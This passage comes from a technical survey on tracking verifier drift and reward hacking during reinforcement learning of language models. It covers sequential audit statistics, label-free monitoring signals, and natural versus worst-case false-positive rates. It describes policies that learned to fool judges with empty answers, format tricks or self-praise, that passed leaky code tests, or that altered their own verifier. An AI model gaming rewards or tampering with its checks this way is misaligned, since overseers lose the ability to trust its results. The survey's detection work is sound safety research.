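The length and intensity of training may matter as well. Drift in the boxed-answer experiments appeared mainly in long runs or at high learning rates. The leaky-tests runs were shorter than their step counts suggest. Their published counts imply two groups of eight programs per step, so the policy trained on each task about three times in 400 steps and six times in 800, which left little opportunity to learn a fault specific to one task. Mahmoud and colleagues made five passes over more than 12,000 prompts, so the policy had tens of thousands of chances to exploit the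 judge's general weaknesses.

The effect of model size is unclear. Errors grew by about the same amount in Mahmoud and colleagues' policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which suggests that size mattered little within that range. But no policy in the leaky-tests study was larger than 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable model might learn to recognise thin test coverage in general, and so exploit many separate gaps in the same way.

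Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy was trained against a model judge ten times under identical conditions. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly by learning to submit empty answers within about 170 steps. An audit of the untrained policy would have given the same result for all ten, so it could not have predicted which runs would collapse.

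## How can drift be tracked while training runs?

Since an audit of the untrained policy can't show which runs will go wrong, a developer has to keep auditing during training. The direct method is to label fresh rollouts at fixed intervals and compare each result with a baseline. Its main problems are the cost of labels and the false alarms from repeated testing.

### A rolling audit

Suppose a developer audits a 500-step run every 25 steps, for a total of 20 audits. At each audit, the developer randomly samples 200 accepted outputs from the latest rollouts, with at most one per prompt. People label them without seeing the verifier's verdict or the training step. Precision was 98% at the start, so if it hasn't changed, about four of the 200 outputs should be wrong. The developer decides in advance to raise an alarm if nine or more are wrong.

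An audit finds nine or more errors, and so raises the alarm, about 2% of the time if precision is still 98% and about 94% of the time if it has fallen to 93%. A fall to 96% doubles the share of rewarded outputs that are wrong, but a single audit raises the alarm only 41% of the time.

These figures assume the developer knows the baseline exactly. If the baseline comes from an audit of 200 outputs with four errors, the true share of wrong outputs could be from about 0.5% to 5%. At a true share of 3%, nearly 15% of audits would raise an alarm even though nothing had changed. It therefore makes sense to use more labels for the baseline than for each later audit. With 20 errors in 1,000 labels, the range narrows to 1.2% to 3.1%.

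Precision can stay the same while f rises, so each audit should also include some rejected outputs. The developer can then estimate the policy's accuracy and calculate f and m.

Labellers may also become stricter or more lenient over the weeks of a long run. Mixing a few dozen outputs from the baseline audit into each new batch, without identifying them, helps distinguish a change in the labellers from a change in the policy.

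### The cost of looking twenty times

If nothing changes, each audit has a 2% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 audits is about one third. Podkopaev and Ramdas show this problem with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). A standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate stayed within that rate when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as data came in, the chance that it had failed at some point soon exceeded 10%.

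A stricter threshold is the easiest remedy. Raising the alarm at eleven errors instead of nine lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 0.25% per audit and just under 5% over all 20 audits. But a single audit then detects a fall to 93% only 83% of the time, and a fall to 96% only 18%.

For this calculation, the developer must know the number of audits in advance. If the run may continue indefinitely, the developer can give each audit a smaller share of the 5% than the last, for example in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th audit. The threshold then starts at nine errors and reaches 14 by the twentieth audit. At that threshold, an audit would detect a fall to 93% only about half the time. Podkopaev and Ramdas find that such corrections greatly reduce statistical power.

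A *CUSUM chart* (short for cumulative sum) loses less, because it adds up evidence from successive audits. After each audit, the developer updates a running total:

new total = old total + errors found − reference value

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. The reference value lies between the number of errors expected at normal precision and the number expected after a drop in precision worth detecting. For precisions of 98% and 96%, the expected errors are four and eight, and the best reference value is about six. Occasional bad audits then cancel out, but a lasting rise in errors makes the total grow.

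The table compares the three rules. The CUSUM rule raises an alarm when its total reaches six, and the delays assume that this total was zero when precision fell.

| Rule | At least one false alarm in 20 audits | Average audits to detect a fall to 96% | Average audits to detect a fall to 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine or more errors in one audit | 33% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Eleven or more errors in one audit | 4.9% | 5.6 | 1.2 |
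| CUSUM total of six or more | 4.5% | 3.6 | 1.3 |

The rules hardly differ for the large fall. For the small fall, from 98% to 96%, the CUSUM chart needs two fewer audits than the single-audit rule with a similar false-alarm rate. With an audit every 25 steps, its delay is about 90 steps instead of 140. If the verifier accepts 500 outputs per step, the small fall adds ten wrong rewards per step, so about 900 extra wrong outputs are rewarded before the CUSUM alarm and about 1,400 before the single-audit alarm. The time people need to label each batch lengthens both delays and so raises both totals.

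### Betting against the baseline

The thresholds above fit one schedule of audits. Some developers will want to look after every label, add an audit when something seems odd, or stop early. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, give a method that stays valid however often someone looks. It treats the test as a game. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that at most a share m of the outputs are wrong. After each label, the auditor multiplies the capital by

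1 + λ(X − m)

where X is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. The stake λ may depend on earlier labels but not on the one about to be revealed. If the claim is true, the capital doesn't grow on average, whatever the stakes, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An auditor who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Statisticians call the capital an *e-value*.

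With m at 2%, a stake of 1.02 is best for detecting a rise to 4%. At that stake, each error doubles the capital and each correct output reduces it by about 2%. An audit with four errors in 200 multiplies the capital by 2⁴ × 0.98¹⁹⁶, or about 0.28 with unrounded factors. An audit with eight errors multiplies it by about 4.9. The next table shows an invented run in which precision falls from 98% to 96% after the second audit.

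| Audit | Errors in 200 | CUSUM total | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 (alarm) | 18.8 |
| 6 | 8 | | 92 (alarm) |

The nine-error rule would have raised the alarm at the fourth audit, and the eleven-error rule would not have raised it at all. The betting test raises the alarm last because it lost most of its capital before the drift began and had to regain it. A longer period without drift makes this delay much worse. After ten audits with four errors each, the capital is about three millionths. If every later audit found eight errors, the capital would take ten more audits to reach 20, or 250 steps at this pace, whereas the CUSUM chart would raise the alarm after three audits.

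Podkopaev and Ramdas describe avoiding this delay by starting a new test at every audit and raising the alarm as soon as any test reaches its limit. This weakens the guarantee to a bound on the average time to a false alarm, which is at least 20 audits with a limit of 20 and at least 400 with a limit of 400. Apart from rounding, the CUSUM chart is a restarted test of this kind, because its total is proportional to the logarithm of the capital counted from the most favourable starting point.

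The stake also affects which drops in precision trigger the alarm. A stake chosen to detect a fall to 93% multiplies the capital by 3.5 at each error and reduces it by 5% at each correct output. If precision fell only to 96%, these gains and losses would almost exactly cancel, and the alarm might never go off.

Betting also produces a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The auditor plays a separate game against every possible value of m, and the 95% interval consists of the values against which the capital has not reached 20. This interval is valid whenever the auditor checks it, while an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

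Podkopaev and Ramdas build their monitor from such bounds. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current error rate exceeds the upper bound on the baseline by more than a chosen tolerance. This accounts for uncertainty in the baseline, but it also means the monitor misses small changes. With 20 errors in 1,000 baseline labels and a tolerance of one percentage point, the current error rate would have to be above about 4% to trigger an alarm, so a fall in precision to 96% would go undetected.

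The tolerance lets the monitor ignore harmless changes. A policy's outputs change at every training step, so an alarm that reacted to any change would go off at once. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a classifier on images of handwritten digits that they had distorted in several ways. Only one distortion, a shift of the digit that looks harmless to people, consistently raised the classifier's error rate beyond the tolerance.

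If the error rate drifts slowly, Podkopaev and Ramdas's method tracks its average since monitoring began, which can hide a late change. After ten audits with 2% errors and five with 7%, the average is only 3.7%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) instead looks for the point where the error rate changed, and detects larger rises sooner on average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on Podkopaev and Ramdas's method and aims to shorten the delay while still controlling false alarms.

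### Verifiers with several parts

When a verifier consists of several checks, a rolling audit can raise an alarm about a part that works perfectly. An example is the box checker that Cieślak and Łubiński tested on solutions that had to be both boxed and correct. They scored it by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random successful output above a random failed one, with ties counting half. For a perfect box checker,

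AUC = 1 − q/2

where q is the share of failed outputs that have a box. Training raised q from 16% to 96%, so the AUC of a perfect checker fell from 0.92 to 0.52, almost the level of a coin toss.

Acting on such an alarm can lead to a worse scorer. In a test on comments labelled for emotions, Cieślak and Łubiński defined success as the absence of both annoyance and gratitude. A scorer built to detect annoyance had an AUC of 0.68 for that task but only 0.44 in the combined audit. A scorer that mixed in gratitude had an AUC of only 0.57 for detecting annoyance but 0.68 in the audit, so a developer who trusted the audit would have replaced the better annoyance detector with the worse one.

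Retraining a component on fresh outputs has a related problem, because a policy that has learned to box every answer produces no examples of a missing box. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend labelling each component separately and keeping outputs that fail it for audits and retraining. In their experiments on electrocardiogram data, retraining on overall success made the component worse at its own task in every comparison, and keeping these failures in the data prevented this.

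### Reusing old labels

A developer with 1,000 labels from an early checkpoint would like to use them again. If the later policy produces the same outputs in different proportions, *importance weights* can correct for the change. Each old output gets the weight

weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

The weighted share of correct outputs among the accepted ones then estimates the new policy's precision. This requires no new labels, since the probability of any text can be calculated under both policies.

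The weights make the labels less informative. The *effective sample size* measures by how much:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of labels. If one of 200 outputs has a weight of 100 and the others have 0.5 each, it is about four, because a single label carries about half the total weight.

Long outputs make such extreme weights almost inevitable. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is the product of one ratio per token. If training changes each token's probability by about 5%, up or down at random and independently, the effective sample size is multiplied by roughly e^(−0.0025 × length). With 1,000 labels, the effective sample size is about 780 for outputs of 100 tokens and about 80 for outputs of 1,000 tokens. For 4,553 tokens, the average length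 in Li and colleagues' test set, the formula gives far less than one, so one output would have nearly all the weight.

The estimate can also be wrong when the effective sample size is large. Suppose the new policy has learned a trick that fools the verifier and uses it in 5% of its accepted outputs, while the old policy used it once in a million. The two policies otherwise behave alike and have the same acceptance rate. None of the 1,000 old outputs contains the trick, so each gets a weight of 0.95. The effective sample size is 1,000 and the estimated precision is still 98%, but the true precision is 93%. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.95 instead of 1, which nobody would notice with real weights because they vary so much. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out, about a related use of importance weights, that statistical guarantees typically become empty when the old data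 don't cover the new.

Old labels are easier to reuse when "correct" refers only to the final answer. If someone has already judged "3/8" to be right for a given prompt, every later output with that final answer gets the same gold label, however long its derivation. New answers still need labels, and the verifier's new errors would appear among those answers.

### Signals that need no labels

Several signals that take less effort than an audit can help track drift between audits, but the training reward isn't one of them. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, the acceptance rate and the share of exploited errors rose together, while the share of correct outputs eventually fell.

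A stronger checker that isn't used in training is more useful. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much, too much for scoring every rollout. The scores it gave peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, Sonnet's scores fell 22 points from their peak.

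Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, because a judge that is always too generous creates one without drift. The gap can also widen without drift. A judge's average score is f + Jθ, so if one judge has a J of 0.8 and the other 0.5, a 20-point rise in accuracy adds 16 points to the first judge's score and 10 to the second's. As long as both judges have a positive J and constant error rates, their scores must move in the same direction. If one score rises and the other falls on the same prompts, at least one judge's error rates must have changed.

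The scores alone don't show which judge's errors changed, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's might have changed with the policy. They therefore also examined which criteria the training judge credited too generously and how the outputs had changed, and both analyses suggested template-like shortcuts.

A second verifier can also score the training rollouts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* distinguishes the disagreement rate from the *exploit-candidate rate*, which counts only outputs that the deployed verifier accepts and a stricter one rejects. Monitoring only the disagreement rate can miss drift. If the deployed verifier's wrong rejections fall from 4% to 1% of outputs while its wrong acceptances rise from 1% to 4%, its disagreement with a perfect verifier stays at 5%, but the exploit-candidate rate quadruples.

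The easiest signals to track are statistics of the outputs, such as their length, the share with a boxed answer and the most common opening words. Tracking them would probably have revealed the single-symbol answers that broke Huang and colleagues' run near step 450.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger checker on held-out prompts | General habits that fool only the training verifier | Errors both checkers accept; faults that exist only on training prompts |
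| Exploit-candidate rate on rollouts | New outputs that only the deployed verifier accepts | Errors both verifiers accept, such as those from a shared answer key |
| Length, format and wording | Sudden tricks with a visible form | Wrong outputs that look like ordinary correct ones |

All three can also raise false alarms. Outputs often grow longer because the policy has learned to reason more carefully, and a strict verifier may reject a new but correct way of writing an answer. Gupta and Joshi advise against using entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training, although outputs did become less varied in Yang and colleagues' study as the policy learned the shortcuts. It is best to use these signals to decide when to label more outputs, and to judge drift from the labels.

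### Dating the start of exploitation

Testing a warning signal requires training runs in which the start of the trouble is known. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such runs by adding a known fault to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and medical questions from HealthBench. One judge scored each answer against its criteria, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a polite closing, self-praise or a particular format.

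This gave eight combinations of dataset and feature. Wang and colleagues defined the start of exploitation as the first step where the bonus had made the two rewards diverge and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result. The policy exploited the fault in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It never did in the other two, perhaps because the features were so rare in those tasks.

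Wang and colleagues then gave the logs to an auditing agent, a language model with tools for reading outputs and running calculations. The agent had access to the prompts, outputs, criteria and total scores, but not the separate bonus. For comparison, they also ran a simpler monitor on the policy's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Run | Odds ratio | Onset (range over thresholds) | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor |
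|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, polite closing | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 | no alarm |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 | no alarm |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 | no alarm |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

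The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in bad ones. Exploitation generally started later when the ratio was low, probably because training on the real task initially discouraged the feature. A developer who suspects a fault could calculate this ratio before any exploitation is visible, although six runs are limited evidence.

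The agent flagged all six runs, and its estimate was usually within 20 steps of the onset. The exception was the format run, where the feature spread slowly, but the estimate still fell within the range. Wang and colleagues calculated the cost for four of the runs, and it averaged about five cents per run.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent only on the six exploited runs, so they don't report how often it raises false alarms. A detector that flagged every run would also have found all six. The two unexploited runs and the runs they trained without any added fault would have been an obvious test for false alarms.

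The agent also worked on complete logs after training ended. It compared early outputs with late ones, in which the feature was obvious, and then searched backwards for the transition. An estimate of step 75 therefore doesn't mean the agent would have raised an alarm at that step of a live run. Its explanations of what changed were less reliable than its estimates of when. In the HealthBench run that rewarded certain words, it named growing length as the shortcut, though the evidence it cited included the rewarded phrase.

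The speed of exploitation is the most useful result for a rolling audit. In every exploited run except the format one, use of the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. An audit every 25 steps would catch such a rise early, but one every 200 steps could miss it until it was nearly complete.

### Reporting the rates at the start and end

Readers of most published studies cannot tell whether a verifier drifted. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi propose that every study measure f and m (or J, with its interval) on outputs from the untrained policy and again on outputs from the trained one. They also recommend separate tests of false positives and false negatives, deliberate attacks on model-based verifiers, and a trusted reward alongside the training reward. Results should cover the best checkpoint as well as the final one.

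Auditing only twice per run keeps the labelling manageable and avoids most of the problem of repeated looks, but it can establish only fairly large changes. With 200 incorrect outputs labelled at the start of the run and 200 at the end, a measured rise in f from 2% to 7% has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9 percentage points. Two audits also can't show when the change happened, or whether the policy tried a trick, stopped using it and later returned to it, as Gupta and Joshi report for policies that could alter their own verifier.

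A developer who saves rollouts throughout the run can audit the middle of it later. If the audits at the start and end differ, labelling a sample from halfway through shows which half contains the change, and repeating this narrows it down further. Four or five more audits are enough to locate a single lasting change among 20 saved checkpoints, provided the change is large enough for each audit to detect.

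## How do natural and worst-case false-positive rates differ?

An audit of rollouts measures how often the verifier accepts the incorrect outputs that a policy currently produces, but not how often it would accept incorrect outputs that the policy almost never produces. A verifier that accepts one in a thousand of the policy's current wrong answers may accept nearly every wrong answer of some rare kind. Further training could make that kind common, and so could a person trying to fool the verifier.

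### From an average to a single failure

People can mean three different things when they ask how easily a verifier accepts wrong outputs:

- The *natural rate* is f, averaged over the incorrect outputs that the policy produces.
- The *best-of-n risk* is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of n incorrect outputs. If its errors are independent, this is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.
- *Existence* is a yes-or-no matter. For a given prompt, either there is an incorrect output that the verifier accepts or there is none, whatever the policy does.

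With a natural rate of 0.1%, the best-of-n risk grows as follows:

| Incorrect outputs | 1 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the verifier accepts at least one | 0.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |

This risk matters when someone uses a verifier to pick a solution from many attempts. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem it can't solve, this verifier will probably approve at least one of them.

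The formula is right when each output answers a different, randomly chosen prompt. For repeated attempts at one prompt, the risk also depends on how the errors are spread across prompts. Suppose f is 10% on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest, so the average is still 0.1%. On one of the prompts where f is 10%, 16 incorrect attempts have an 81% chance of producing at least one false positive. On a randomly chosen prompt, even 10,000 incorrect attempts have only a 1% chance, because 99% of prompts never produce a false positive.

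A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some probability. So if the verifier accepts any incorrect output, the best-of-n risk approaches 100% as n grows, although the n required may be too large to sample in practice. Searching for such an output is faster than waiting to sample one. The *worst-case rate* is the error rate on outputs that someone searched for or constructed.

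### What an attack measures

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used language models to attack the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The attacking model proposed up to three patches per task. Rajan ran the tests on each patch, then compared those that passed with the correct patch on a handful of inputs. A task counted as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the correct one.

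| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable, counting only inputs that the task describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown part of the correct patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests. Across its three runs where it could see part of the correct patch, Sonnet 5.5 beat 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) at least once, so repeating the attack also raised the rate. Rajan concludes that a hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker. The last column is the stricter measure, since a patch that differs from the correct one only on inputs the task never mentions may be a valid alternative.

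Gupta and Joshi quote the same audit's older figures of 18.4% of tasks for a single attempt and 28.5% for repeated attempts. Rajan's first version counted 14 hackable tasks, but three of them passed only with the correct fix.

None of these percentages is the false-positive rate f, because a hackable task counts once however often the policy would exploit its fault. If 8% of tasks have a fault and the policy exploits it in 1% of its attempts at those tasks, only 0.08% of all attempts are false positives. In Rajan's results for DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%), but only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models (0.9%) were judged wrong.

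Rajan also examined patches that tests had accepted for use in training data. Language models reviewed the patches and marked 6.9% as wrong in one collection, 5.4% in a second and 2.3% in a third. These are natural rates, but their denominator is accepted patches, so they estimate 1 minus precision. The two higher figures exclude patches identical to the correct one, and would be slightly lower if those were included.

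Natural rates also depend on the definition of "wrong". Rajan confirmed an error only if running the patch showed that it broke a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. Another audit, TestJack, used a different rule and different trials, and rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts.

A verifier can have faults that an attack fails to find. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, an attacking agent with up to an hour per task beat none of 61 graders. Rajan then took correct outputs for 40 of the tasks and damaged them in known ways. Five graders accepted a clearly wrong version, and four of those were among the 61 that the agent had failed to beat.

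The gap can be very large for model judges. Gupta and Joshi report that four well-known judges accepted between 6% and 81% of responses that contained no solution and were chosen to fool them.

### How far training could raise a rare error

The more a policy changes, the more common a rare error can become. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures this change by taking the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, then averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's outputs. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

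Suppose that the policy starts with a false-positive mass p, and that training moves it by a divergence D. Sort all its outputs into two groups, one for those that are both incorrect and accepted and one for all others. Grouping outputs can't increase the divergence, so the new mass q satisfies

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

This is a mathematical derivation, not a measurement from a training run. The table gives the highest q that it allows.

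| Divergence D | Ceiling if p = 0.1% | Ceiling if p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 12% |
| 6.9 nats | 100% | 66% |
| 11.5 nats | 100% | 100% |

Reducing the initial false-positive mass by a factor of 100 only lowers the ceiling by about half at 0.1 or 1 nat. A policy with an initial false-positive mass of p can reach 100% once D equals ln(1/p).

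D is the divergence over whole outputs, whereas training logs often give it per token. Outputs in Li and colleagues' test set average 4,553 tokens. At that length, about 0.0015 nats per token adds up to about 6.9 nats, so even this small divergence per token puts the ceiling at 100% for a probability mass that started at 0.1%.

Training would reach the ceiling only if it made wrongly accepted outputs more common and scaled down everything else, including correct outputs. The reward can't do this by itself because, as with the leaky unit tests, it leaves the ratio of wrong to correct among accepted outputs roughly unchanged. If 45% of outputs on a prompt are correct and accepted and 0.1% are wrong and accepted, the false-positive mass can rise only to 0.2% while that ratio stays fixed. If only 0.01% were correct and accepted, it could rise to 91%.

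Real training can exceed these limits, because what a policy learns on one prompt changes its outputs on others. In one arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier also accepted answers close enough to the right one, and its f rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps.

### Which faults training finds first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether an audit before training can predict which fault a policy will exploit. They listed 14 patterns of empty or deceptive answers and measured how often each of seven model judges accepted each pattern. They also measured how often the starting policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, produced each pattern. They multiplied these two rates together, then by the 256 outputs in a training step, to get the pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of times it is rewarded per step at the start of training.

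For example, a pattern that makes up 2% of outputs and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A pattern that makes up 1% of outputs and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The policy gets more rewards from the more common pattern, even though the judge is weaker against the rarer one.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests in which one of two patterns was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy exploited.

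A pattern's exposure is its natural false-positive mass multiplied by the number of outputs. A worst-case audit measures how often the judge accepts a pattern but not how often the policy produces it, so it can't show which fault will matter first. The acceptance rate does help predict which pattern the policy will exploit next. In six runs the policy later exploited a second pattern, and each time the judge accepted that pattern more often than the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, only outputs that earn rewards more reliably have an advantage over it.

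The results also help to explain the collapse near step 450 described earlier. A fine-tuned judge failed in training, although it had looked about as robust as the original when its acceptance rates were averaged over broad categories of deceptive answers. Lyu and colleagues found that the rate for a single string can differ from its category's average by up to 67 percentage points. The fine-tuned judge accepted two strings on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

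Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, patterns with higher exposure didn't spread. This fits the calculation above, in which a fault can take over only where correct answers earn few rewards.

However, Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy the patterns before it would exploit any of them. Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original model matched one of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards for these patterns per step. The patterns that later became dominant had earned at least 234 rewards before they did so, which would take about 7,800 steps at that rate, and the runs lasted only 300. The experiment therefore shows which fault becomes dominant once several are within reach, but it is weaker evidence of how often a policy that hadn't been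 taught the patterns would find one.

The initial exploitation rate is a poor predictor of when exploitation becomes common if the training set-up varies. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 runs on programming tasks with two known loopholes, and defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs exploited a loophole. Some policies that began with a higher exploitation rate reached onset much later than others. The order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt all affected the timing. These results are compatible with the finding of Lyu and colleagues, because they compared faults within runs that shared one set-up.

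Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks the shares of correct, exploiting and other outputs for each prompt. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset of exploitation in eight new set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same set-up were off by 23.5%, because onsets vary a lot between runs. The simulator needs earlier runs with the same loophole and pool of prompts, and a program that detects the exploit, so it can't predict exploitation of a fault that nobody has noticed.

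### Estimating errors too rare to sample

Several methods estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in the available sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses each prompt's probability of producing an unwanted behaviour. This probability is more informative than the result of a single attempt, because a prompt with a 1% probability will usually look harmless when tried once. The method measures how these probabilities rise among the riskiest prompts and extends the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

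In the tail, −ln(−ln p), where p is a prompt's probability, should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in the sample. In the invented example below, −ln p shrinks by a factor of 1.5 for every tenfold increase in prompts.

| Riskiest prompt in | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the behaviour | 0.1% (measured) | 1% (measured) | 4.6% (forecast) | 13% (forecast) |

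Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their forecasts about harmful information were within a factor of ten. The forecasts extended up to three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. They work only if the later prompts come from the same distribution and the riskiest prompts in the sample already follow the trend.

Jones and colleagues did not test verifiers. For a verifier, p would be the chance that the policy produces a wrongly accepted output on a given prompt. To estimate p, an auditor would usually have to sample many outputs for each prompt and label the accepted ones. That is far more work than computing the probability of one known text, as Jones and colleagues mostly did.

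Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They estimated how often random inputs would lead a small model to output a particular token. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model and used more than four billion random samples to determine the true values.

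Importance sampling, described earlier as a way to choose labels, worked best. Here it has to search for inputs that make the event likely, and its estimate is zero if it finds no example. Wu and Hilton's alternative can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has observed, because it splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent. Their tests covered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were drawn independently, both much simpler than a long solution to a mathematics problem.

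*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest events, and that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which a real audit wouldn't have. The paper's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the last. The method replaces the independence assumption with a fitted model of the activations, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on how well that model fits.

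Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were about equally harmful. When underestimates were much more harmful, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could do better, because it tends to overestimate.

| Method | What it needs | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tail forecast (Jones and colleagues) | A probability for each sampled prompt | Same distribution of prompts; the trend continues |
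| Importance sampling (Wu and Hilton) | The probability of each input; a search that finds examples | The search reaches every important kind of example |
| Recombined activations (Wu and Hilton) | Access to the model's activations | The two parts are independent |
| Chain of steps (Parulekar and Liu) | Access to the model's activations | The fitted model matches the real activations |

All four methods describe a fixed model, so their estimates can go out of date during reinforcement learning, just as an audit of one checkpoint can.

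### Which rate to use

The natural rate measures how often the verifier is rewarding wrong outputs now. An auditor needs it to correct a checkpoint's score or compare two checkpoints. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports stable results, which suggest that the rate may also stay useful for a whole run. A developer who rejected every verifier that an attacker could fool might have none left. Jones and colleagues add that a search for failures can find some that are too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss others because it covers the wrong inputs.

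Worst-case errors matter because reinforcement learning searches for outputs that the verifier accepts, so a low average false-positive rate offers little protection if one of the errors is easy to learn. Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier that accepted near misses evenly around the right answer made accuracy plateau, while an uneven version led to collapse even though it accepted fewer wrong answers. Worst-case results are therefore more useful than the average for deciding which faults to repair before a run, whether a verifier is fit for long training, and how often to audit it.

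Neither rate can replace the other, so a report should give both, with their denominators. The figures below are invented.

| Measurement | Result | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Natural f at this checkpoint | 3 of 3,000 incorrect outputs: 0.1% (95% interval 0.02% to 0.29%) | Correcting this checkpoint's score |
| Best-of-16 risk, from the same labels | 1.6% (0.3% to 4.6%) | Choosing one of 16 attempts |
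| Attack by a named model, three attempts per prompt | Succeeded on 12 of 50 prompts | Repairing the verifier; approving a long run |
| Successful attack patterns among saved rollouts | 0 of 20,000 (at most 0.015%) | Deciding which repair is most urgent |

The last row shows how often the policy produces a known attack pattern. Counting that pattern in saved rollouts takes no gold labels, so a developer can repeat the count throughout training. At 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears in 0.015% of outputs would be rewarded at most about 0.04 times per step, far below the 1.92 at which patterns began to take over in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. That threshold comes from one small policy and one training set-up, so it is better to watch for a rise in the count than to treat 1.92 as a safety limit.

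A report of the attack result must also describe the attacker, what it could see, how many attempts it made and how much the result varied between runs. Someone must check that the attacker's outputs that passed the verifier are incorrect. When Rajan withheld the correct patch from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the passing "exploits" were the correct fix.
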